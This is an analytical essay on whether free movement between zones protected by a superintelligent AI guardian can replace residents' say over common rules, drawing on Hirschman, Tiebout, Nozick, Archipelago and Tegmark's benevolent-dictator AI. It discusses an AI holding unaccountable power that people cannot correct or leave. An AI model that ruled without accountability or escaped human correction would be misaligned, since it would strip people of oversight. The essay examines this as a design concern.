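# Can freedom to move between AI-protected communities replace a say over the rules that govern them all?

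## What do "exit" and "voice" mean in a world of AI-protected zones?

Some proposals for a future with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking, would divide the world into many self-governing communities. A single AI would keep the peace among them, enforce a few common rules, and guarantee that anyone may leave one community and settle in another. Residents could choose their community, but they would have no vote on the common rules and could not move anywhere those rules don't apply.

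*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that no established literature deals directly with a superintelligence that holds a limited governing role above human institutions, so the concepts have to come from older subjects. The most useful are the economist Albert O. Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice". Exit means leaving a group or place instead of trying to change it, while voice means any attempt to change a group's rules from within, by complaint, protest, argument or vote.

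### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew out of a puzzle from his study of development projects. Nigeria's state railway ran badly and was losing freight to trucks, even peanuts, a bulky crop grown in the north some 800 miles from the ports that should have suited rail best. A simple economic model predicts that a firm will respond to lost income by improving or closing, but the railway did neither.

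Hirschman's explanation had two parts. The managers had little fear of losing customers because they could count on public money to cover the losses. And the customers who minded bad service most, who would have made the most trouble if they had been stuck with the trains, were the first to leave. After they switched to trucks, few people remained with both the motive and the influence to press for a politically painful overhaul, so on this account the competition protected the bad management. This is a single case, and there is no similar railway without truck competition to compare it with, so it works better as a source of hypotheses than as proof.

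In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, a later article that applied his theory to governments, Hirschman complained that economists had been so taken with competition that they disregarded what voice could contribute, while political scientists had overlooked exit. His best-known target was Milton Friedman, who favoured school vouchers because parents could then express their views by moving their children to another school, without going through what Friedman called "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman answered that the direct way to express a view is to express it.

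Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously*, an essay prompted by the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, sets out when Hirschman expected each remedy to work. Exit works on an organisation in a competitive market, which can notice a drop in sales, investigate it and improve the product. Voice works on a monopoly, because dissatisfied members cannot go elsewhere and management has to deal with them somehow. Problems arise between these two cases. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, customers who switch among them put little pressure on any of the three. If the parents who complain most take their children out of the public schools, officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman described the relation between the two remedies as hydraulic, meaning that pressure released through exit is no longer available to drive voice.

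Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is the attachment that makes a person stay in a declining organisation and speak up when she could leave. This was the weakest part of the theory. Schoppa reports that in 1974 the political theorist Brian Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could use to account for almost any outcome. Barry also objected that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions. A person can protest on the way out, or stay and say nothing. Both cases matter in a world of zones, where a quiet resident may be content or may have given up.

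### Two tiers of rules

In this report, a zone is a community with its own local rules, and people can change which local rules they live under by moving to another zone. The guardian is the superintelligent AI that protects the zones. Framework rules, such as a ban on war or on building a rival AI, are the same in every zone. The framework is the guardian together with these rules.

Suppose that Ines, an engineer, lives in a zone that forbids alcohol and closes its shops on Sundays. Another zone, forty minutes away by train, has bars, Sunday shopping and higher taxes. If the Sunday rule annoys her, she can argue against it in her zone's assembly or move there. Now suppose that the guardian also limits how much computing power a private person may own, because a big enough cluster could train a rival AI. Ines accepts the aim but thinks the limit is ten times stricter than safety requires.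 The limit is the same in every zone she could move to.

Ines has internal exit, meaning she can move between zones while remaining under the framework. She does not have outside exit, because the designs under discussion do not let her leave the framework. She has local voice, a say over the rules of her own zone, only if that zone grants it. She lacks framework voice, a say over the rules that bind every zone. Internal exit and local voice can help her with the Sunday rule, but not with the computing limit.

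Large internet platforms already work somewhat like this. Frey and Schneider (2020) point out in *Effective Voice* that a user who quits an online community in disgust often remains on the platform that hosts it, and that the company may even profit because her departure sharpens its advertising profile of her. Leaving the platforms themselves is harder. They cite the sociologist Janet Vertesi, who tried to keep large technology companies from learning that she was pregnant. The attempt strained her relationships, forced her to reorganise her digital life and ended with her building her own mobile phone. Vertesi had an outside exit, though she could use it only with great difficulty, whereas Ines has none at all.

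Frey and Schneider's main purpose was to distinguish two kinds of voice. Effective voice, such as a vote, has a binding effect through a transparent process. Affective voice, such as debate, tries to move and persuade, and it brings redress only when those in charge choose to listen. Frey and Schneider don't rank one kind above the other, and affective voice can get results, as when a revolt by Reddit's volunteer moderators helped bring down the company's chief executive. A single ballot can turn out to be either kind. In 2009 Facebook let its users vote on a change to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30 percent of active users, about 60 million people, took part. About 600,000 did, so the result was only advisory.

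By this test, residents would lack an effective voice over the framework, which is the say at issue here, if nothing obliged the guardian to act on what it heard. That would be true even if the guardian held hearings, read every petition and often changed its mind.

Hirschman's scheme now applies at two levels. The zones resemble firms in a competitive market, where exit has a chance of working. The framework that governs them all resembles a monopoly, where Hirschman would have looked to voice, but these designs give people no effective voice at that level. Loyalty also works differently there, since it cannot hold people back from leaving a framework that nobody can leave.

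### What a say is for

Whether anything can replace a say depends on what people want a say to do. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, observed that democratic theory mostly assumes a fixed membership with an effective voice, and argued that the right and the means to leave can also give people power, particularly those who have no voice. Exit may therefore do some of what people want a say to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry collects most of the reasons philosophers have given for wanting a vote, and these can be sorted into six jobs.

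One job is to fit rules to the people who live under them. John Stuart Mill argued that when every subject holds a share of power, those who decide have to take more people's interests into account. There is some evidence for this. After African Americans regained the vote in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state than before. Moving can also produce a fit, but the rule stays the same and the person goes where a better one is in force.

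Having a say also restrains rulers. Amartya Sen argues, for example, that no large famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Politicians who face elections and newspapers have a reason to respond when poor people go hungry. A ruler who fears losing residents may have a similar reason, but only if the ruler needs them.

The third job is to find and correct mistakes. One argument for giving voters this job rests on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If voters judge a question independently, vote for what they believe, and are each more likely than not to be right, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as their number grows. With 1,001 such voters, each right 55 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But real voters are seldom independent, and a superintelligent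 guardian might be more accurate still. John Dewey's argument holds up better under such a ruler. He thought that even experts who know how to solve a problem need ordinary people to tell them where the trouble is. A guardian may be able to design a better computing limit than Ines could and still not know how the present one burdens her.

The arguments so far value a say for its results. Pure instrumentalists hold that only results count. If they are right, we should prefer a guardian that governs better without a vote, and Plato's case for rule by the wise returns with a much stronger candidate for ruler. The remaining functions of a say are harder to hand over to a guardian, because at least part of their value does not depend on results.

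Consent is one of these. John Locke held that people who agree to form a political society thereby agree to majority rule, and that a government may tax property only with the consent of a majority of the owners' representatives. A long-standing problem with majority rule is that the minority must live under decisions they voted against. At the local level, moving seems to handle this better than voting, since Ines can move to a zone whose Sunday rules she accepts without first persuading half her neighbours.

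The fifth job is protection against arbitrary power. Philosophers in the republican tradition call a person dominated when a power can interfere with her at will, even if it never does. Having a say is one way to control such a power.

Last, having a say expresses equal standing. Peter Singer argues that when people insist on different ways of arranging a life they share, each in effect claims to be dictator over it. He considers an equal vote a fair compromise because everyone gives up the same amount. Niko Kolodny argues that people with more power to coerce others have a higher status, and that only an equal share in political power prevents this. It is less clear what follows when a machine has the power to coerce and all humans equally lack it.

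Moving might do the first of these jobs very well and the last not at all, and it might do any of them for local rules but fail for framework rules. So we have to ask the question separately for each job. Warren (2017), in *A Problem-Based Approach to Democratic Theory*, recommended a similar approach to democratic theory because he thought debates between whole models of democracy had become unproductive, and that it was better to start from the problems a political system has to solve.

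### A guardian that keeps its word

Comparing exit and voice requires assuming that the guardian means well and keeps its promise of free movement. A hostile superintelligence could close the borders as easily as it could ignore the ballots, so neither exit nor voice would be worth much against it. The comparison does not assume that the guardian is infallible or that residents can verify its good will. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* warns that citizens may be unable to tell whether a vastly more capable party treats them as equals, even if it does.

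Arbitrary power is still a worry when whoever holds it means well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives the standard examples of a slave whose well-meaning master leaves him alone, who is still a slave, and a colony that an empire governs lightly but could govern as harshly as it liked, which is still a colony. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that a parliament that can compel the American colonists to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last. Critics reply that domination is only a roundabout name for insecurity, so people whom nobody is likely to interfere with have lost no freedom. If the critics are right, people lose no freedom by living under a reliably kind guardian.

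Republicans disagree about what makes a power non-arbitrary, and whether the guardian's power is arbitrary depends on which view is right. Some say it is enough that publicly known rules reliably control the power. A guardian that could not depart from a published framework might then pass, even if residents had no vote. Others say that the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A guardian whose framework residents cannot alter fails that test, however gently it rules.

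## Who has described such a world, and what say do its residents get?

People were designing worlds of voluntary communities long before anyone proposed an AI to protect them. Much of the appeal is the freedom to leave. *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014), a blog post that groups several of these schemes together, describes exit as fast, clean and peaceful, and voice as slow, messy and often coercive. But communities that share a planet need some common rules, and each designer has had to decide who makes them or leave the question open.

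### Nozick's imagined worlds

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick based the best-known version of such a world on a thought experiment. In it, you can create any world you would like to live in by imagining it. You can fill it with other people, but they have the same power. Anyone who can imagine a better world may leave for it, and the people in that world may leave it in turn. Nozick called a world an association if all its rational inhabitants may leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some of them may not. An association is stable if no member can imagine another that she would rather join and believes would last.

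A stable association could not have a tyrant. Suppose ten people produce 100 units of goods, and the founder produces 5 but takes 55. The other nine get 5 units each. Without him they would produce 95 units, more than 10 each, so they would all leave for a copy of the same world that does not contain him. More generally, no smaller group inside a stable association can do better on its own.

The same reasoning sets the terms of entry. Members will accept a newcomer only if they gain at least as much from her presence as they give up to get her. She can imagine any number of other associations that would like to have her, so they bid against one another until she receives roughly what she contributes. Nozick compared them to firms competing for a worker. Nobody votes or files a complaint, and people get good terms because others would lose something if they left. A person who would take more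 than she brings gets no offers, unless she finds a group whose members have all accepted some other principle, such as equal shares. Nozick presented this as an intuitive argument and admitted he had not proved that any stable association exists.

He thought the nearest equivalent on Earth is a wide range of communities that people can join if the members accept them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. He listed four differences from the thought experiment. We cannot create the neighbours we want. Finding out about other communities and moving to them costs money. Communities get in one another's way and may fight. Some will also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, or stop them from going. Because of the last two differences, somebody on Earth has to protect the power to leave, which the thought experiment takes as given.

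Nozick assumed that some central authority would prevent invasions, settle disputes between communities and enforce the right to leave, but he said little about who that would be. He wanted its form to stay open to improvement, but he set aside the problem of controlling such a powerful body because he had nothing to add to the usual writing on federations and checks and balances. A superintelligent guardian would take on this role and make the problem of control much harder.

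Nozick was more definite about the communities themselves. Anyone may found one, since nobody has to join it, and it may impose restrictions that he would not allow a state to impose, such as limits on which books may circulate. He recommended the arrangement partly because it forces nobody's utopia on anyone else. But he worried about the person who has settled in a community that then changes around her. He proposed that, on joining, she could contract for compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure. This would give her money to leave rather than a vote on the change. He offered no similar payment for changes to the rules that govern all the communities.

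### Patchwork

In *Patchwork* (2008), Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, proposed replacing existing governments with tens or hundreds of thousands of small sovereign realms, with no central authority above them. A joint-stock company would own and govern each realm "without regard to the residents' opinions", and residents who disliked the government could and should move. "The design is all 'exit,' no 'voice,'" he wrote. *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021) discusses his ideas as part of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that would turn states into "gov-corps", governments run as companies.

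That is true only of the residents, because the shareholders of each realm choose its chief executive and so have what Frey and Schneider would call an effective voice. Yarvin expected the shareholders to use it well because they would all want the realm's property to gain value, and realms would have to compete for residents as firms compete for customers. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson objects that people without the capital to set up their own private state would be free only to choose which "techno-feudal lord" rules them.

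Yarvin's realms apply a harsher form of Nozick's condition for entry, in which newcomers must be profitable to the owners rather than benefit the members. For people who would cost every realm more than they brought in, Yarvin proposed permanent confinement in sealed solitary cells with a virtual-reality connection, which he offered as a humane alternative to genocide.

No guardian stands above the realms, so peace among them depends on the system remaining stable. Yarvin acknowledged that the realms could merge into one centralised state, fall under the control of the strongest, or split into two camps and fight a world war. He treated preventing this as an engineering problem of security, but free exit depends on solving it. If a powerful realm closed its borders, its residents would have no higher authority to turn to.

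### Archipelago

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) restored a central authority. Cave Complex's anthology *Patchwork, A Reader* prints his essay immediately before Yarvin's, although the two men wanted different things. Yarvin wanted to get rid of democracy, while Alexander wanted people who felt oppressed to have somewhere else to go.

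In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives found one community, free-market purists another, and some people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. Communities usually have a charter that sets out their ideals and form of government, so how much say residents have in their own community depends on whether its charter establishes an absolute monarchy, a direct democracy, or something in between.

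The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, whose duties multiply. It bans war between communities and commands an army they all fund. It stops communities from harming one another through pollution such as carbon emissions. It blocks unwanted media and goods, so that a community without television can stay that way. Anyone who wants to leave can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov will destroy a city that tries to prevent this. It also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities. It runs a capital that admits anyone, and it collects taxes, possibly including an extra one on parents who move to a high-tax community for its schools and leave once their children have finished.

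Most of these duties exist because free movement either fails to solve a problem or creates one. Nobody can escape a warming climate by changing islands, and a child cannot leave for a place she has never heard of. Communities may turn newcomers away, so there has to be a capital, and the extra tax is needed because leaving is so easy. Someone in UniGov has to decide how much carbon is too much, which kinds of upbringing are abusive, and what a fair account of the other communities would be. UniGov therefore has a larger role than the libertarian's night-watchman state, to which Alexander compared it and which does little except prevent violence.

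Alexander described no procedure for residents to change such decisions, though he may have imagined one, since he mentioned "Archipelago politics" once in connection with the extra tax. He also supposed that residents would be fiercely patriotic about the Archipelago and that most would happily pay its taxes. He called this a fantasy, and did not think the whole scheme practical, partly because few people use the chances to leave that they already have.

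A pseudonymous critic in an online forum called the arrangement taxation without representation. The critic asked who would control the army, who would choose the teachers and the curriculum, and what checks would apply, and found no answers in the essay. Alexander had presented the islands as a way to live with differences of opinion, but the critic replied that they make opinions meaningless, because a government in which the islanders have no part makes the decisions that matter.

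The commenters who disagreed mostly defended the use of thought experiments. One said that no model transfers completely to the real world, but that a good one brings out something important. Another said that Archipelago helps us judge whether a real change, such as the secession of California or Texas, is a step in the right direction. These are fair defences of the essay as Alexander meant it, but they don't answer the complaint about taxation. That complaint matters more once someone treats the story as a plan, because a real UniGov would need officials and some way to remove them.

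### An AI in charge, and a waiting room

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) includes a scenario, called the "benevolent dictator", in which the ruler is a machine instead of a wizard. A superintelligent AI runs the world for human happiness and divides it into sectors with themes such as knowledge, art, religion and games. Its universal rules forbid people to harm one another, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds local rules. A person who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from that sector. The AI gives all children a basic education, in which they learn that they are free to move.

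This design comes closest to the world of guardian and zones. Tegmark imagined that its residents would live comfortably, but that some would still wish people had more freedom to shape their society. They keep this to themselves because they think it would be suicidal to challenge the AI. Some resent a universal rule, such as the limit on how many children they may have, and they can't escape it by changing sectors, just as Ines can't escape the limit on computing power. Tegmark made these people up, so they are not evidence of how anyone would feel. But they show why complaints and moves between sectors would be a poor measure of consent there, since the people with the deepest objection neither complain nor move.

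In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic grant-maker, gives residents more control over the choices on offer. His utopia relies on digital people, minds that run on computers. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to a world like ours but without evils such as disease and hunger, another to a life of constant pleasure, and the other two to worlds in between, where people make and enjoy elaborate art and games. She also chooses how she can reconsider. She might remember the waiting room and return whenever she silently recites a pass code, or forget it and find herself back there after ten years. Anyone may design a new world and add it to the list, even one with its own waiting room.

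Somebody has to keep the doors working, remove and restore memories, and make sure that people who remember the waiting room cannot reliably convince those who chose to forget. Karnofsky does not discuss who would do this or how citizens would correct them. A woman who had chosen to forget would depend entirely on whoever did this work, because if the ten years passed and nobody brought her back, she would never know.

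### Designs that leave room for politics

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the philosopher William MacAskill's "viatopia" as an intermediate condition from which people could still reach a near-best future without having committed to any particular one. MacAskill wants many moral views to be able to flourish there. People would put off irreversible choices until they had thought for longer, so the common rules ought to be provisional. The survey points out that this leaves open what would stop a provisional arrangement from becoming permanent and who would decide when the thinking is done.

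Max Ramsahoye's *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (2026) comes closest to giving people a say over the framework. Ramsahoye takes Nozick's plan as a model for the world after advanced AI and argues that today's system of states would have to develop into something like a democratic world federation. The federation would protect the freedom to leave and enter communities, let dissatisfied groups found new ones, and contain cultures that try to take over the rest. A "moral parliament" of AI representatives, one for each culture, would mediate disputes and help make decisions for everyone.

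He endorses the Internet Government, an early-stage project of the Society Library, as a model for this parliament. Its designers intend it to represent perspectives instead of people. It would replace majority rule with a mathematical test of whether a proposal addresses every legitimate concern. This could give cultures an effective voice, but individuals would have one only indirectly. Suppose Ines shares her zone's outlook on nearly everything except the computing limit. An AI that speaks for the zone's culture might never raise her objection, and if it did, somebody would still have to decide whether it was legitimate.

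Much depends on who decides which cultures count as expansionist. Ramsahoye argues that if communities cannot defend themselves against manipulation, the system may have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the article, points out that closed borders and filtered information protect a community from takeover but also trap its members and suppress dissent. An authority that guarantees both cultural protection and free exit will keep having to choose between them.

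### The designs side by side

| Design | Who makes the framework rules | What the rules cover | Who may found a zone | Where people go if no zone admits them | Can residents amend the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for utopia | A central authority of unspecified form | Invasion, disputes, individual rights, the right to leave | Anyone who can attract members | No guaranteed place | Its form may improve, but no procedure |
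| Patchwork | No authority above the realms | Only what keeps the realms secure from one another | The owners of a territory | Sealed cells with virtual reality | No; shareholders choose each realm's executive |
| Archipelago | A wizard, then UniGov | War, pollution, unwanted media, exit, children, taxes | Any group with enough support | The capital | No procedure |
| Sector System | The AI | Violence, weapons, rival AIs, family size | No such right described | Other sectors | No |
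| Waiting room | Not stated | Access to the doors, memory, the rule for reconsidering | Anyone who designs a world | Any of the doors | They can add worlds, but no way to change the waiting room |
| Viatopia | Not settled | Keeping future options open | Not settled | Not settled | Meant to be revisable, but no procedure |
| Meta-utopia of 2026 | A democratic federation with AI representatives | Entry, exit, new communities, expansionist cultures | Groups dissatisfied with every existing zone | A new community of their own | Through AIs that speak for cultures |

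Four of the seven designs let dissatisfied people start a new zone elsewhere, while only the 2026 meta-utopia describes a body through which they might influence the common rules. Archipelago's capital is the kindest provision for people whom every other community rejects, but UniGov rules it directly, so they get both their local rules and the framework rules from a government they cannot change.

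### An enforcer that nobody can leave

Residents' lack of a say is partly an oversight, but it also has a structural cause, which *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explains in terms of enforcement. A right to leave is worth little if the ruler you want to leave can ignore it. Someone must therefore be able to overrule every ruler, and nobody can be free to leave that enforcer's reach. If a zone's government could withdraw from the guardian's authority whenever it liked, one that planned to trap its residents would withdraw first and then close the border.

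This is a strong argument against letting governments opt out. It is a weaker argument against letting one adult live alone beyond the guardian's reach, because she would have nobody to trap. A designer who wants to keep her in needs another reason, such as the danger that she might build a rival AI or raise children who could not leave.

The survey's author doubts the problem is fatal, since classical liberals have always relied on a state to protect people's freedoms. But citizens of a liberal state can vote out its leaders and can usually emigrate. People under a guardian could do neither, and the guardian could be vastly more capable than they are.

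The guarantee of free movement also has to last, because nobody could rely on it if the guardian could drop it next year. Yet a rule against permanent rules would itself have to be permanent. The survey suggests treating the framework like a constitution, hard to amend but not impossible, and concedes that a rule can be so hard to change that it is permanent in practice. A framework that can be amended also raises the question that exit was supposed to avoid, which is who has the power to change the rules. These designs mostly do not give that power to the residents.

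The enforcer might also have to decide what kinds of minds anyone may create. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that someone could engineer digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. Nozick's thought experiment raised the same problem, since a person could imagine a world full of slaves who want above all to live there. He excluded such cases by stipulation, but an actual enforcer would have to exclude them by law.

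## Which rules can people choose by moving, and which can they not?

The designers of these worlds expect people to find rules that suit them by moving. The standard account of how that might work comes from an article on American suburbs that long predates proposals for an AI guardian.

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) responds to a problem that the economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had raised about public goods. Samuelson defined a public good as one that each person can use without leaving less for anyone else, such as national defence. A shop learns what its customers want because they have to pay to get it. A government cannot learn this way how much residents value a flood wall, because the wall protects them whether or not they have paid. If it taxes residents according to what they say the wall is worth to them, a sensible resident will name a low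 figure and let her neighbours pay. No market will therefore lead to the right level of spending on the wall, even though one exists.

Tiebout accepted this argument for national governments but rejected it for many local ones. A family leaving the city can choose a suburb with expensive schools or one with a municipal golf course, but to get either it has to live in that suburb and pay its taxes. He wrote that there is "no way in which the consumer can avoid revealing his preferences". Even if local governments don't try to please anyone and keep their taxes and services fixed, people will move to the places that suit them.

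He imagined lifeguards across the country winning higher wages. Taxes rise in every town with a beach, and residents who hardly ever swim must decide whether avoiding the extra tax is worth the trouble of moving inland. If enough of them move, the country employs fewer lifeguards. The amount of lifeguarding then better matches what people are willing to pay for, without anyone having voted on it.

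### What a guardian could supply

Tiebout's model depends on many assumptions. People must have fixed preferences and move freely to whichever community best suits them. They must know what every community charges and provides, have many communities to choose from, and have the same income wherever they live. No community's services can help or harm its neighbours. Each community must also have a size at which its services cost least per resident, and must try to reach that size and stay there.

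Tiebout assumed that everyone lives on dividends. A guardian could make this true more easily than any real government has. If machines did most of the work, the guardian could pay each person an income that she kept when she moved between zones.

Information would be fairly easy to provide too. The guardian could publish honest comparisons of the zones and arrange trial visits, though it could not tell Ines what she will want after ten years somewhere else. It could pay her fare and guarantee her right to move, but she would still have to leave her friends behind. It could also open new zones wherever enough people asked for one.

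Some things stay scarce no matter how many zones there are. In Tiebout's example, the residents of a town of 13,000 want 500 yards of beach and have 600. The population cannot double without crowding the beach, so latecomers have to accept the nearest substitute. Even a guardian, which could build another beach, could not recreate Venice with its history.

Another difficulty is that what one community does can affect its neighbours. If the next town sprays its elms against Dutch elm disease, my town's elms are safer, and if its police are useless, my town suffers. Tiebout thought large effects of this kind might call for joining services together, as with the state police and the FBI. A guardian would have to do something similar, as UniGov does with pollution in Archipelago. So a guardian can make the assumption of no spillovers true for the local rules only by adding to the framework rules.

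### When people sort badly

Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, proved that in a strict version of Tiebout's model, people settle into an arrangement where no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. But the proof rests on assumptions so special that they make the public goods "essentially private". If a town with twice as many people needs twice as much of every service, its residents save nothing by sharing, and each might as well live in a town of one. Tiebout had already said that the most extreme form of his model might amount to "making each person his own municipal government".

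Bewley then loosened the assumptions and built examples in which the good result fails. In some, no arrangement is settled, so somebody always has a reason to move. In others, people may settle into an arrangement that wastes something they could have had. Rhode and Strumpf (2001), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, cite his examples for one cause of trouble. Services may get cheaper per person as a community grows, which gives people with different wants a reason to crowd into the same large place.

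A simple example, not one of Bewley's, shows how people can stay apart when they would all be better off together. Twenty music lovers live in ten zones, two in each. A concert hall costs 200 and is worth 15 to each of them. If all twenty lived together, they could pay 10 each and gain 5. But anyone who moves alone creates a group of only three, to whom a hall is worth 45 in total, so nobody moves and no hall is built. A guardian could solve this by collecting a promise from each person to move if the other nineteen do.

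It would have more trouble with people who never settle. Rhode and Strumpf recount an argument by the economist Bruce Hamilton that poorer families have a reason to move into rich communities, where they can get good services for less than the average cost. The rich then have a reason to leave, and the poor have a reason to follow them. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Market for Local Public Goods*, defends the idea of a market in communities against a similar objection, that too many households will crowd into the best places. He argues that zoning prevents this by limiting who can build there. But a zone that limits building in this way is no longer open to everyone, so a guardian that promised entry to all would remove one of the things that make sorting work.

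The number of people who want a kind of zone can also fail to divide evenly into zones of the right size. Epple and Nechyba, in *Fiscal Decentralization*, call this the "integer problem". If 250 people want a kind of zone that works properly only with exactly 100 residents, 50 are left over.

Epple and Nechyba also discuss what we can learn from house prices. If buyers pay more for a house where taxes are low or schools are good, they are evidently choosing between places partly by what the local government does. The higher price also means there are too few such places, because if anyone could open another, the difference would disappear. A guardian could watch for these differences and open more zones of the kind people pay most to enter. But it couldn't learn from them what people think of its own rules, because those apply on both sides of every border.

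### Why moves say nothing about the framework

The point about house prices holds for moves in general. Write a resident's welfare as *u*(*x*, *g*), where *x* stands for the local rules of her zone and *g* for the framework rules. She lives in zone A and is thinking of zone B, and moving would cost her an amount *m*. She goes if

*u*(*x*_B, *g*) − *u*(*x*_A, *g*) > *m*.

Moving changes *x* from *x*_A to *x*_B and leaves *g* as it was. Now suppose that she hates the framework. We can represent this by adding to her welfare a large negative number, *h*(*g*), which depends on the framework and on nothing else. It enters both terms and cancels:

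[*u*(*x*_B, *g*) + *h*(*g*)] − [*u*(*x*_A, *g*) + *h*(*g*)] = *u*(*x*_B, *g*) − *u*(*x*_A, *g*).

She therefore makes the same moves as a neighbour who loves the framework but shares her feelings about the zones, and even someone with a complete record of everyone's moves could not tell which woman loves the framework.

The framework can still affect where people go. A strict limit on computing power might make a zone full of engineers dull, and Ines might leave it for the seaside. Someone who saw many engineers make the same move after the guardian tightened the limit would learn that the tighter limit had changed which zone they liked best, but not whether they were worse off or by how much, because *h*(*g*) cancels here too. It would stop cancelling if Ines had an outside exit, because she would then be comparing life under the framework with life beyond it.

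Tiebout never claimed that moving could settle such matters. He said that Samuelson and Musgrave's analysis still held for federal spending, and he contrasted defence with radio broadcasting. A keen listener may be willing to pay more for broadcasts than her neighbour does, but a citizen who wants a large army is not content to let her neighbour pay less for it. In Tiebout's account, the majority decides how much the country spends on defence. The ban on building a rival AI is like defence, because people who want the ban want it to bind everybody. But under most of the designs, no majority can decide how strict it should be.

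A guardian that wanted to know what people thought of its rules would therefore face Samuelson's problem again. If it asked Ines how much the computing limit hurts her, she would have a reason to exaggerate. If it offered to relax the limit and charge each person what the change was worth to them, she would have a reason to understate that value. A superintelligence might know her well enough to work out the answer, but it would have to learn that from something other than her choice of zone.

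### Ninety people and a bad rule

Suppose 90 people belong to three groups of 30, and each group wants a different local rule. A person gets 10 units of welfare from the rule she wants and 4 from either of the others. If all 90 live under one local rule, 30 get 10 and 60 get 4, for a total of 540. If each group has its own zone, everyone gets 10 and the total is 900.

A new framework rule might leave each of 60 people 3 units worse off and each of the other 30 people 1 unit better off. The losses would total 180 units and the gains 30, so the rule would do net harm of 150 units.

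| | One local rule for everyone | A zone for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Without the framework rule | 540 | 900 |
| With the framework rule | 390 | 750 |

Sorting adds 360 in either row, more than the 150 that repeal would add. But people cannot gain that 150 by moving, however they arrange themselves. A vote among all ninety would gain it, since 60 people would vote for repeal and 30 against. Separate votes inside the zones would not repeal the rule. If its opponents are spread evenly, they have 20 of the 30 votes in each zone, so all three assemblies could condemn the rule and it would stay in force.

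Voting can also go wrong, because it counts how many people are on each side and not how much they care. If the numbers are reversed, the framework rule takes 3 units from each of 30 people and gives 1 unit to each of 60. The rule still does harm overall, since the losses come to 90 and the gains to 60. But the majority now likes it and votes to keep it, so the total with sorting is 870 when it could have been 900.

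The losers might be able to pay the majority to repeal the rule. If each of the 30 paid 2.50, each of the 60 could receive 1.25, which is more than the rule is worth to them, and all 90 would gain. Rhode and Strumpf use a similar idea in their model, where majority rule with such payments leads a community to the policy with the highest total welfare. But the bargain requires people to be honest about how much the rule harms them, and the majority must have the power to repeal it.

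Even an ideal framework would leave some people unhappy, and we can use the same model to see how much of that unhappiness a say could remove. Suppose each person's loss is the square of the distance between the rule she has and the rule she wants. A community then minimizes its average loss by setting its rule at the average of what its members want. That minimum is the variance of their wishes, a standard measure of how far they disagree. For local rules, sorting can reduce it to zero by putting people who agree in the same zone.

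For framework rules, the community is everyone. Suppose half of all people want a computing limit of 2 and half want 8. The best single limit is 5, at which each person loses 9. If the guardian bans private computing clusters, which is a limit of 0, one half loses 4 and the other half loses 64, an average of 34. Giving people a say could remove up to 25 of that 34. Neither voting nor moving could remove the remaining 9, because people who disagree have to share one rule.

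### Fewer rules at the top

That remaining loss goes away only if the communities stop sharing the rule. If the framework rule in the first version of the example could safely become a local one, the 60 people who dislike it would live without it, the 30 who like it would keep it, and the total would rise to 930, compared with 900 if it were repealed for everyone. People can choose more of their rules by moving when fewer rules are set at the top. Rhode and Strumpf make a related remark about real governments, that central provision of services limits what people gain from sorting.

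More local rules do require more zones. If every group splits the same way over the former framework rule, the ninety people need six smaller zones instead of three. Each further yes-or-no rule doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten rules allow 1,024 and twenty allow more than a million. Long before there were that many, Ines would have to accept some local rules she disliked to get the ones she cared about most.

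Some rules have to be common to all zones. Sunday closing in one zone has little effect on the others, but a single zone that built a hostile AI could destroy the rest. The computing limit falls in between. If Ines is right that it is ten times too strict, the guardian could raise the common limit tenfold and let each zone adopt a lower one. People who feel safer with small computers could live together, and Ines could live elsewhere. But someone would still have to decide, for every zone, how much computing power is safe.

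### Voting inside the zones

So far each zone's local rules have been fixed, as in the original model. In many of the designs a zone could let its residents vote on them, which might help or hinder the sorting. Kollman, Miller and Page (1997) studied this question with a computer simulation in *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*. The Computational Model Library's *Tiebout sorting* is a later reconstruction of the program, and its results fit those of the 1997 simulation fairly well. In the reconstruction, citizens vote for parties and move when they expect another jurisdiction to serve them better, while the parties adjust their positions to win more votes.

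Kollman and colleagues found that the best voting system depends on whether people can leave. Systems that become more unstable as citizens' wants grow more varied did relatively badly when everyone lived in one jurisdiction and relatively well when there were several. In an earlier working paper, *A Comparison of Political Institutions in a Tiebout Model*, Page, Kollman and Miller (1995) explained that such systems can do better with several locations because they improve how people sort themselves among them.

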